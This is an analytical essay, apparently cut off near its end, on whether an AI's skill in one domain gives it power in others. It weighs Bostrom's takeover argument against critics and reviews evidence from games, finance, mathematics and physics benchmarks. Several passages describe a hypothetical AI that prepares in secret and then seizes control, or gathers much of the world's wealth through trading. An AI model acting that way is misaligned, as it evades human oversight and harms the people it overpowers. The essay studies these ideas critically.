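# Does skill in one domain give an AI power in others? The evidence from 2015 to 2026

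## What the argument said in 2015

A superintelligence is a machine that outperforms people at cognitive work in virtually every domain of interest. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". The modern debate took shape in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how such a machine might arise and why it might be dangerous. Some of Bostrom's critics accepted that machines could outdo people at many tasks but rejected his conclusion. They argued that being very good at one thing does not make a system good at everything, and that intelligence does not make it powerful.

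Economists call a good fungible when one unit can replace another, as any dollar can replace any other. By extension, a capability is fungible if its owner can turn it into capability or power in another domain. "Non-fungibility" refers to related arguments that several people made between about 2014 and 2018, each for their own reasons, rather than to a single text from 2015.

Other sceptics of the time objected on grounds of timing. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from March 2015, Dileep George of the AI firm Vicarious said the field was "a long way away" from anything that should worry the public, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, stressed how hard human-level AI would be to build. This objection lapses once capable systems exist, whereas an objection about fungibility applies most to capable systems.

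### Bostrom's case and the machines of the day

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humans dominate other animals because human brains have some capabilities that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Similarly, he argues, a machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could become extremely powerful, possibly beyond anyone's control.

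Bostrom's sixth chapter explains how skill in one domain could give a machine power in others. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary from late 2014, lists the six "cognitive superpowers" that he thought would matter most to a machine seeking control: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. Bostrom allowed for machines that start with very different sets of skills, and thought that a few narrow skills could produce the others. For example, a system strong in AI research might build social skills for itself. In his takeover scenario, researchers first create a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main source of its own improvement and acquires whatever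 superpowers it lacked. It prepares in secret and finally acts in the open.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the argument on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, identifies the key premise that a seed superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on earth, including people, under its control. The non-fungibility arguments are objections to either that premise or the step before it, from having a few skills to having all of them.

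Critics could point to many AI systems of the period whose skills were narrow. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described a neural network from the company DeepMind that learned seven Atari video games from the raw pixels on the screen, by trial, error and reward, with the same architecture and settings for each. The 2015 version played 49 games and exceeded human level on 29 of them, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). But DeepMind trained a fresh network for every game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. The system also did poorly at games with long stretches without reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2015 and 2016,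 learned first from a large collection of human games and could play only Go.

Generalization is correct performance on cases that differ from those seen in training. Transfer is a change in ability at one task caused by training on another, and it can be positive, zero or negative. An Atari network trained on Breakout generalized to screens that were not in its training data, but its skill did not transfer to Pong. The method could train networks for many games, but each network played only one, so an observer in 2015 could take the same experiment as a sign of coming generality or as proof of how specialized machine skill was.

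### Davis: more intelligence need not mean more power

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote one of the more careful reviews of the book. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) praised Bostrom's survey of the routes to machine intelligence and objected to nearly everything after it. Bostrom writes equations that treat intelligence as a single variable that grows over time. Davis expected him to defend this as a simplification, and replied that the argument depends on it rather heavily, because without a single quantity there is much less reason to expect a quick passage from human to superhuman level. Davis agreed that speed and memory are quantities, but wrote that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and that a faster machine only saves time, since a slower one can do the same work given more time.

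The technology writer Kevin Kelly repeated this complaint about measurement on his website The Technium, noting that benchmarks exist for particular skills such as speech recognition but that no measure exists for intelligence as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) later rejected what it calls the linear model, on which all intelligent beings fall roughly on one scale. It concludes that an absurd error on an easy task does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a brilliant score on one kind of test does not justify assuming broad ability.

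Davis also challenged the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom had observed that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humanity its spectacular physical power. Davis replied that the much larger increase over all of earlier animal evolution had no such effect. Bostrom had also compared a superintelligent machine and a person to a person and a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison. He gave the name "virtual omnipotence" to the opposing assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would very quickly acquire enough technological prowess and social skill to outsmart eight billion people who did not want to be enslaved.

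Davis's elephant example is vivid but not a strong argument, because he says himself that science has no useful measure of intelligence across animals. He can know that an elephant has a bigger brain than a mouse, but not that it has more of what Bostrom meant by intelligence. His evolutionary point is stronger. If brains grew for hundreds of millions of years without giving animals much dominion, human power must have depended on something more specific than brain size. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* suggested the ability to store knowledge and pass it on. On that account, a machine's advantage would lie in bandwidth, storage and retrieval. Computers are good at all three, so the account offers little reassurance about AI.

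### Lee: computing power is fungible, knowledge is not

The argument takes its vocabulary from an article the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote for the news site Vox in August 2014. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarizes his five reasons. First, intelligence takes more than computation. A brilliant English speaker locked in a room with stacks of books about Chinese will never become fluent, because most of what one needs to solve hard problems "isn't written down anywhere". Second, machines depend on people for energy, materials and repair, and robots that could replace those people would need further robots to maintain them. Third, a simulated brain would drift away from the real one as small errors compounded, as they do in weather forecasts. Fourth, relationships matter more than intelligence for gaining power, which is why societies do not put chess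 prodigies in charge. Fifth, as intelligence becomes abundant, value shifts to scarce things such as land and energy.

Most of that list concerns power, but Lee developed the remark about unwritten knowledge nine years later in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a late 2023 essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI. He recalls that Bostrom had not convinced him in 2015 and restates why. Chess has simple, deterministic rules and no hidden information, so more computing power always produces stronger play. But in translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organization, knowledge matters at least as much as computation. Lee writes that knowledge, unlike computing power, is not fungible, so extensive knowledge of French literature will not help a system design better rockets. He concludes that rocket companies will build, or help build, the best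 AI for rockets, and chip companies the best AI for chips. He expects the world to have many AIs with different strengths, none able to take over.

Lee distinguishes two theses. The weak one is that AI systems will eventually outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, which he thinks may well be true. The strong one is that a single system will master a wide range of tasks so quickly that it can take over the world. He rejects the strong thesis, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners fail because useful economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people.

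The step from French literature to rocket companies is too quick, because one system can hold knowledge of both, as a library does, even if knowledge of one is useless in the other. Lee also needs a premise he takes from Hayek, that the valuable knowledge sits in private databases and in employees' heads, out of reach of whoever trains the general system. So his forecast depends on who can get the data, which has more to do with firms and contracts than with learning, and on whether computation can produce knowledge that nobody has written down. A reader who replied to the Understanding AI essay raised this second point, citing AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, which learned chess by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish, a leading chess program built with a lot of human chess knowledge. Chess allows millions of free trials, but for the rest of the world Lee gives the example of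 Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials for a light-bulb filament. Each trial of that kind takes time, equipment and usually other people. When Lee raised this difficulty with Bostrom in an interview, Bostrom suggested that a cleverer designer would look for designs robust enough to work without much testing, like toy bricks that click into place.

Two critics sharpened the distinction between ability and power in 2018. One of them, Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, accused the other side of shifting between using "intelligence" to mean cognitive ability and using it to mean the ability to achieve goals in general. In Vinding's thought experiment, everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, but cars go no faster and power stations produce no more energy. Better engineers would improve them in time, but Vinding estimates that most machines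 and energy technology run at 15 to 40 percent of their maximum physical efficiency, which leaves room for it to double perhaps twice. The thought experiment shows that cognition is one input among several. It is weaker evidence of how soon the other inputs would limit progress, because a cleverer population could also build more power stations, though Vinding thinks existing technology would tightly constrain this.

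*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from December 2018, identifies three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. A runaway rise in intelligence looks plausible if intelligence is a single quantity. The full set of superpowers looks plausible if intelligence already means being able to do everything people do, but quite implausible if it means only planning well, because using natural language and manipulating people demand much more than planning. The essay concludes that no one meaning makes every step of the argument likely. Probably the best short reply came from a commenter, who said that a system could improve itself along several dimensions at once, without intelligence being a single quantity.

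### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said this followed from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He added that every existing intelligent system was specialized: AIs in tasks such as Go, octopuses in being octopuses, and humans in being human.

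The theorem is correct and easy to prove. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose a function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner sees its value at some of them. Of all the functions that agree with those values, exactly a fraction 1/k give each possible output at any particular unseen input. A learner that starts out treating all functions as equally likely therefore knows no more about the unseen inputs after training than before.

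In their example, inputs and outputs run from 0 to 18, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these data, about 288 quintillion, and they divide evenly among the nineteen possible outputs for 0. One of them takes the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19. It sends 0 to 9, and it fits the three observations as well as the simple function that sends every number to itself. Almost anyone would guess that 0 goes to 0, because they prefer the simple function. That preference comes from the learner, not the data, and is called inductive bias. Learning the bias from earlier problems does not help, because the same count applies to the sequence of problems.

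All this assumes that every possible function is equally likely. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems in the 1990s, describes this uniform distribution as a tool of proof in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), and warns against treating the theorems as an argument for it. An algorithm does well when it is aligned with the problems it is used on. Wolpert also cautions people who dismiss the theorems that merely observing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not show which algorithm to use. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the exact condition. For a finite set of equally likely functions, all optimization algorithms perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that any reshuffling of a function's values among its inputs gives another function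 in the set. They judge that problem classes relevant in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, illustrates the point with coin flips. A rule that always predicts heads with probability 0.73 is perfect for a coin with that bias but useless for most others. Laplace's rule of succession predicts heads with probability (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It nearly matches the fixed rule on that coin within a couple of hundred throws, and it also adapts to any other bias. A person is more general still, because a person notices when heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third probability of heads. None of these predictors beats chance over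 all conceivable sequences, but some are more general than others in a world with patterns. Yudkowsky likewise argues that humans are more general than octopuses, citing the fact that humans have walked on the Moon.

Experiments support the assumption that real problems have structure in common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured a dataset's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Most of the real datasets they tested could be compressed, which is almost never true of randomly generated data. They also took tables about airline delays and ad clicks, which have no visual content, rearranged the rows as images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned the labels well enough for the team to prove bounds on their error. The language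 model GPT-3 strongly favored sequences with short descriptions, and even untrained networks of the same type tended to favor them.

So the theorems do not settle whether each field needs its own AI. Goldblum and colleagues argue for general learning methods, but DeepMind had a general method in 2015 and still needed a separate network for each Atari game. The mathematics does not settle whether training on one subject helps with another. Ebtekar and colleagues also leave room for something close to Lee's view. The ideal general learner they discuss falls behind any rival by no more than a constant, but that constant becomes large when the rival is a specialized method built on background information that the general learner lacks. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* says that a machine only needs to perform well in most environments, but that even such a machine might be very hard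 to build, and no theorem has answered that worry.

### Bensinger's reply and Chalmers's version

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered Davis in February 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He thought Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom's book contains. People have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent, and a machine could have the same kind of advantage over people.

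Bensinger concedes that advanced AI will probably specialize in some domains and neglect others, and notes that the AI of 2015 was already superhuman at chess and mental arithmetic and subhuman at much else. This pattern is now called a jagged profile, meaning abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look similar or easier. Stuart Armstrong had already modelled a lopsided intelligence in 2014. In people, many test scores correlate with a single number, known as g, but Bensinger saw no obvious reason to expect anything as informative for machines. Bostrom, whom he quotes, had made the same concession in the book, arguing that if someone established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving IQ tests.

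Bensinger could give up the single quantity because the philosopher David Chalmers had already shown how to argue without it. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G can build systems with still more G, in at least the same proportion. H is any capacity that people care about, such as doing science, making weapons or taking over the world. In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is some particular reasoning ability. If people can build systems that program better than they do, and those systems can build better ones in turn, G explodes. H then explodes too, provided the two are suitably linked and nothing intervenes.

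The link between G and H can be weak. Chalmers defines "loose tracking" to mean that, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system in the relevant class exceeds that level of H. The connection need only hold for one type of system that people could build. H need not rise in the same system, as long as a better programmer can build a separate system that has H. For example, a brilliant programming machine with no social skill would satisfy the argument if it could write a program that had social skill.

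But loose tracking does not specify how much G must increase to produce a given gain in H. Chalmers gives the example of a hundredfold gain in H that takes a thousandfold gain in G, but the definition would still hold if it took a billionfold gain. The conclusion would then be true in principle but irrelevant for any date that anyone plans for. Chalmers acknowledges that the link is an assumption. He lists "correlation obstacles" among the obstacles to an explosion, such as a runaway growth in programming ability that brings no gain at solving scientific or social problems, or at waging war. He calls the extent to which different capacities increase together a substantive open question, though he suspects that enough of them do.

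Bensinger turns this into questions about how AI will develop. Will the first superintelligent system come from self-improvement, and will some ability such as programming drive that self-improvement? Will gains in that ability accelerate, or repeatedly stall? Will they spread to other abilities, so that a system that happens to get better at programming also gets better at physics and psychology, or will those lag far behind? If the gains do spread, will that take decades or hours?

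He also disputes Davis's remark about speed, arguing that saving time is the very power that worries Bostrom, who thought a millionfold speed-up over the brain physically possible. At that rate, a group of artificial scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years' worth in a day. Bensinger admits in a note that if a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, building it may take longer than all the thinking, and people would have time to notice. Lee's story about Edison describes the same bottleneck, but he and Bensinger disagree about how much of an AI's path to power it would slow.

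Both sides expect an AI's abilities to be uneven, so unevenness alone does not settle the dispute. Critics can point to a system that programs superbly but fails at simple physical reasoning, but Bensinger predicted such a profile. Defenders need to show more than excellence at ten tasks, since that does not establish that skill at any of them helped with an eleventh. The two sides disagree about whether strength in one area can repair weakness in another, how many resources that would take, and whether the remaining weaknesses would prevent the system from gaining real control.

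### Four claims

The critics' arguments contain four separable claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialization: the best AI for each field will be one built for that field, from that field's knowledge | Purpose-built systems keep outperforming general ones on the field's real work | General systems match or beat them, with no special access to the field's private data |
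| Transfer: training in one domain adds little to ability in others | Extra training in one domain leaves scores elsewhere unchanged, or lowers them | Scores rise in domains that the extra training did not cover |
| Joint progress: an AI's abilities in different domains will not improve together | Successive systems advance in some domains and stand still in others | Scores rise together across many domains, including ones that developers did not target |
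| Power: superior cognitive ability does not by itself give control over people, money or machines | More capable systems gain no more control than weaker ones in the same position | More capable systems, with the same access and resources, gain markedly more control |

The claims are separate, and one can be false while another is true. Suppose a company trains one network on law, medicine and computer code together. The network might beat every specialist, which would refute the specialization claim, even if learning one subject did nothing to improve its skill in the others, as the transfer claim holds. Abilities can also improve together without any transfer, because developers spend more on data and computation for all of them at once. Testing for transfer therefore requires an experiment that changes the training and holds the rest fixed, since scores could rise with or without it.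 Strong transfer between neighbouring subjects, such as mathematics and physics, is also compatible with a jagged profile overall.

The power claim is the most independent of the four. It could hold even for a system that matched the best human expert in every field, if that system lacked money, hands and permission. A single narrow skill could also make it false. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagined an AI that could only trade shares, but did so well enough to gather a large part of the world's wealth. It would need no transfer of skill, because money can buy nearly everything else. Another participant replied that the world would close the stock markets and make traders sign paper in person rather than tolerate such dominance by one actor.

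## The track record of specialized and general-purpose systems

The specialization claim is the easiest of the four to check, because developers have built specialized and general-purpose systems for the same jobs and published the scores. In 2017 the strongest game-playing systems still needed a separate network for each game. In 2023 a general-purpose language model beat a purpose-built finance model on most of the tests that researchers ran on both.

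### From one network per task to one for many

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, shows how a general method can produce narrow systems. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search program uses those numbers to choose which continuations to explore, and so finds better moves than the network would pick alone. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, starting with random moves and no knowledge beyond the rules. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search selected, and its estimates towards the results of the games.

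*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in less than two. In matches of 100 games, it lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. It examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. But the team trained a separate instance for each game, and *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Lee predicted that the best AI for each field would be built for that field, from that field's knowledge. The separate training fits the first part of this prediction, but AlphaZero's win over Stockfish contradicts the second, because AlphaZero used none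 of the chess expertise that people had written into Stockfish.

DeepMind next trained one network on many tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes this network, Gato, which converts words, patches of an image, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into a single stream of numbers called tokens. It learns to predict the next word or action. At test time, a recorded demonstration at the start of the stream indicates which task to do. With 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Gato learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of them, it scored over half as well as a system expert at that task.

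Half of an expert's score is a low bar, and a direct comparison by Reed and colleagues favoured specialization. They trained a network of the same design and size as Gato on only 51 Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. Only about a tenth of Gato's training sequences came from those games, so the specialist had more practice on them and could use all its capacity for them. The team had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and suggested that a larger version would do better. *RoboCat* (2023), a follow-up on robot arms, supports that guess. A single network trained on 250 tasks outperformed networks trained on one task each, and was only three to six times their size.

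Language models removed the need for a list of tasks. GPT-3, released in 2020, learned to predict text from a very broad collection. A user could then put a few solved examples of a new task into the prompt, and the model would often complete the next one with no further training. Until then, teams had usually taken a smaller pretrained model and fine-tuned a separate copy for each job, which meant training it further on labelled examples of that job alone, so a copy tuned to judge the mood of a news story could not also answer questions about a balance sheet.

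### Finance: BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Wu, İrsoy and colleagues argued in *BloombergGPT* (March 2023) that general models could not replace domain-specific ones, and that most applications at Bloomberg, the financial data company, would do better with a model for finance. They trained a 50-billion-parameter model on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training it at $2.67 million. BloombergGPT beat earlier models on financial tasks by wide margins.

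OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on public tests, along with the best small models that other teams had trained for each test. The scores below are out of 100. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
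|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the mood towards a particular company or topic | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answering chains of questions about financial reports | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests. On the fifth, finding names, BloombergGPT narrowly lost to GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half its size. The small models clearly won on headlines and names, and on a further test of identifying how two companies or people are related. In 2023, then, a large model built for a whole field was a worse choice than either a larger general model or a small model built for one narrow task.

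The small models also depended on training text that resembled the test. The one that scored 83 at finding names had been trained on similar financial documents. The same method trained on general text scored 17, well below GPT-4 given no examples.

This comparison does not isolate the value of training on financial text. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 won because it was bigger, and they took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper. They also left out Bloomberg's internal tests, which Wu and colleagues considered closest to the intended use. But a bank could have used the comparison to decide what to buy in 2023.

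Bloomberg is also close to an ideal case for Lee's view that valuable knowledge sits in private databases, because the company had been collecting financial documents for forty years. Yet web pages made up 42 percent of the training text, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis made up less than 1 percent. A firm's private knowledge may be very valuable but too small in volume to shape a model that needs hundreds of billions of tokens.

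### Competition mathematics, 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets elite school pupils six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports how two purpose-built systems performed on that year's problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and used the AlphaZero algorithm to learn from each proof that passed. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program for geometric deduction. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

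A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, scored 35. It read the official problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the 4.5 hours that contestants get, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI's system got the same score, as Willison (2025) noted under the same title.

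Both entries mixed general and specialized training, so this was not simply a win for a general-purpose system. Google gave that version of Gemini extra training on theorem-proving data, a curated collection of high-quality solutions and some general tips on olympiad problems. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, and a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean for it to practise on. The later entry, a year on, relied much more on general training and scored higher.

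### Research in 2026

By 2026 general-purpose models were solving problems that human specialists had failed to solve. In May, OpenAI released a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI attributed it to a "general-purpose reasoning model" that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed, with results in fields as far apart as group theory, coding theory and lattice cryptography.

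In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Executives said it had taken roughly 10,000 agents (copies of a model working with tools) and millions of dollars (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Costs then fell quickly. On October 6, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced a large batch of results that had taken an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI listed 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, and 42 percent came with complete Lean proofs. By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

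OpenAI published the largest results on October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and with it the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. They had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about how long a basic logic problem must take to solve.

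OpenAI said it had not trained the May model specifically for mathematics, but it described the model behind the October 6 results only as an "internal frontier model", which could mean anything from ordinary training to very extensive training on proofs. A general-purpose model can also have had far more mathematical training than any mathematician, since "general-purpose" refers to a model's intended use, not its training.

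Physics offers a cleaner test because the systems were ordinary commercial products. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research problems in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. One problem concerns a black string (a stretched-out relative of a black hole) in four dimensions. A solver has to find a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them numerically. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

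OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's coding tool Codex, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Some of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions. As recently as February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* found research-level problems "mostly unsolved" by the models it tested.

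Chandra and colleagues also ran the problems with web search switched off, and Astra still solved 46. They infer that the leading models have memorized much of the physics literature. This counts against Lee's argument from knowledge, because one system held the written knowledge of dozens of specialties and could calculate with it. The agents lacked something closer to the unwritten knowledge Lee described. In the team's experience, the agents chose dull problems when asked to propose new ones and were poor at switching to a related question when the original was too hard. The team calls these impressions, not measurements, and offers them as a possible reason why agents had not yet made a breakthrough in the field.

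### Where specialists still lead

Purpose-built systems still lead in chess, protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and driving. In these fields, the task has a fixed form, and its inputs and outputs are mostly not words. A chess engine turns a position into a move, and a weather model turns a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds into a later grid. Most of these fields also have a clear test of success, such as a checkmate, a measured protein structure or the next day's weather. Developers have, or can generate, huge amounts of exactly the right kind of data. Speed often matters too, since a very large network would be too slow to control a car or Gato's robot arm. The small finance models that beat GPT-4 at finding names also had a fixed task and plenty of matching examples.

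Private knowledge explains less of this than Lee's argument implies. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, learned from structures that biologists had deposited in a public archive, and researchers train weather models on public records. Chess programs can learn from games they play against themselves. Driving fits Lee's argument best, because companies collect the data with their own fleets and keep much of it private.

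### Borrowing a specialist's skill

A general model does not need to match a specialist if it can use one. To call a tool, the model writes a command in an agreed format. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model is working from. A language model that passes a chess position to Stockfish and repeats the answer plays at Stockfish's level without having learned chess. OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models, released in 2025, to reason about when and how to use tools. The agents in *TheoPhysEval* also depended on tools. One of the 50 problems requires a full numerical simulation of air or water flowing over a plate, which no language model carries out without external software.

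Tool use lets a general system do both a specialist's narrow job and the work around it, so the general system can be the best one to use even when the specialist is better at the narrow job. Tool use also weakens the argument that private data gives specialists an advantage. *FinGPT* points out that BloombergGPT could turn plain English into valid queries for Bloomberg's database. Any general model that can write such queries can use forty years of records without training on them if Bloomberg gives it access, so exclusive data protects a firm's position only while the firm controls access.

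A model that relies on outside tools or sources still needs judgment to apply them correctly. On the black-string problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas for a four-dimensional question. On another problem, Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a reference paper even though the question specified different data. It did not make this mistake with web search off. A tool's owner can also withdraw it, but cannot withdraw a skill that the model has learned.

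### The case for specialization since 2019

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the most developed account of the specialized future in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so AI research could be automated without any single machine improving itself. Together, the services could do everything Bostrom's superintelligence could, but none would be a general agent with its own goals.

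Drexler wrote when fine-tuning a separate model for each job was normal. Contrary to what he expected, one pretrained model now does work that he would have divided among many services. How people use these models looks closer to what he described. For example, the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes were parts of an organized effort with a defined goal. But agents that run on the same model share its abilities and faults, whereas separately built services would not.

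In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should specialize because evolution and markets both reward whatever fits a niche best, and AI faces the same pressure. A system that spreads a fixed budget over many tasks has less for each, and tasks can interfere with each other during training. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, though it does not settle the question for real problems. Their main example of success is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and they doubt that a machine built both to do that and to fold laundry will be the best at either task.

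They also accept that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. But they think specialization still helps, because a future protein system may need less knowledge of proteins from its designers and still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaZero is a good example of a specialized system that needed little human expertise. They propose aiming for an AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

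The argument holds for a fixed budget, as Gato's 23 Atari games against the specialist's 44 illustrate, but budgets are not fixed. A developer can spread the cost of a general model over customers in every industry and so spend far more on it than any one industry would, which may explain BloombergGPT's defeat. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a generalist might match a specialist if it recovers specialization internally, for instance by routing different inputs to different parts of its network. That exception makes their claim hard to refute, since they could describe any winning generalist as a collection of specialists. Bostrom would also be just as worried about an AI that can quickly learn to beat people at anything they do under the new name.

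### What the winners had already studied

The record refutes the specialization claim for much of the work people do with text, mathematics and code. It cannot refute the transfer claim, because a generalist that wins in ten fields may have been trained on all ten. Gato is the clearest example, since DeepMind trained specialist agents on the control tasks, recorded what they did, and trained Gato to imitate the recordings. Gemini had olympiad training, and Astra had evidently learned from the physics literature. Their scores in those fields cannot show whether learning physics made any of them better at mathematics, or whether they could handle a subject they weren't trained on.

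Reed and colleagues tested this on a small scale by teaching Gato tasks left out of its training. In every robot recording used in that training, the arm stacked a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60 percent of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

The team also withheld four simulated tasks and compared smaller versions of Gato that had trained on different data. For balancing a pole on a cart, training on everything worked best, while training on text and images alone gave no benefit. For a robot assembly task, training on text and images alone made the network worse. It helped with a navigation task, perhaps because the scenes resemble photographs. For the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do better than every version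 that had some.

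## Correlations between abilities across models

Reed and colleagues controlled Gato's training, so they could leave a task out of it. Outsiders cannot do that with GPT-5 or Claude, but they can compare published scores to see whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. This is the obvious way to check the claim that an AI's abilities in different domains will not improve together.

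The data form a score matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks). The correlation between two columns, say mathematics and law, is a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the two scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. A rank correlation compares only how the two benchmarks rank the models, regardless of the sizes of the scores.

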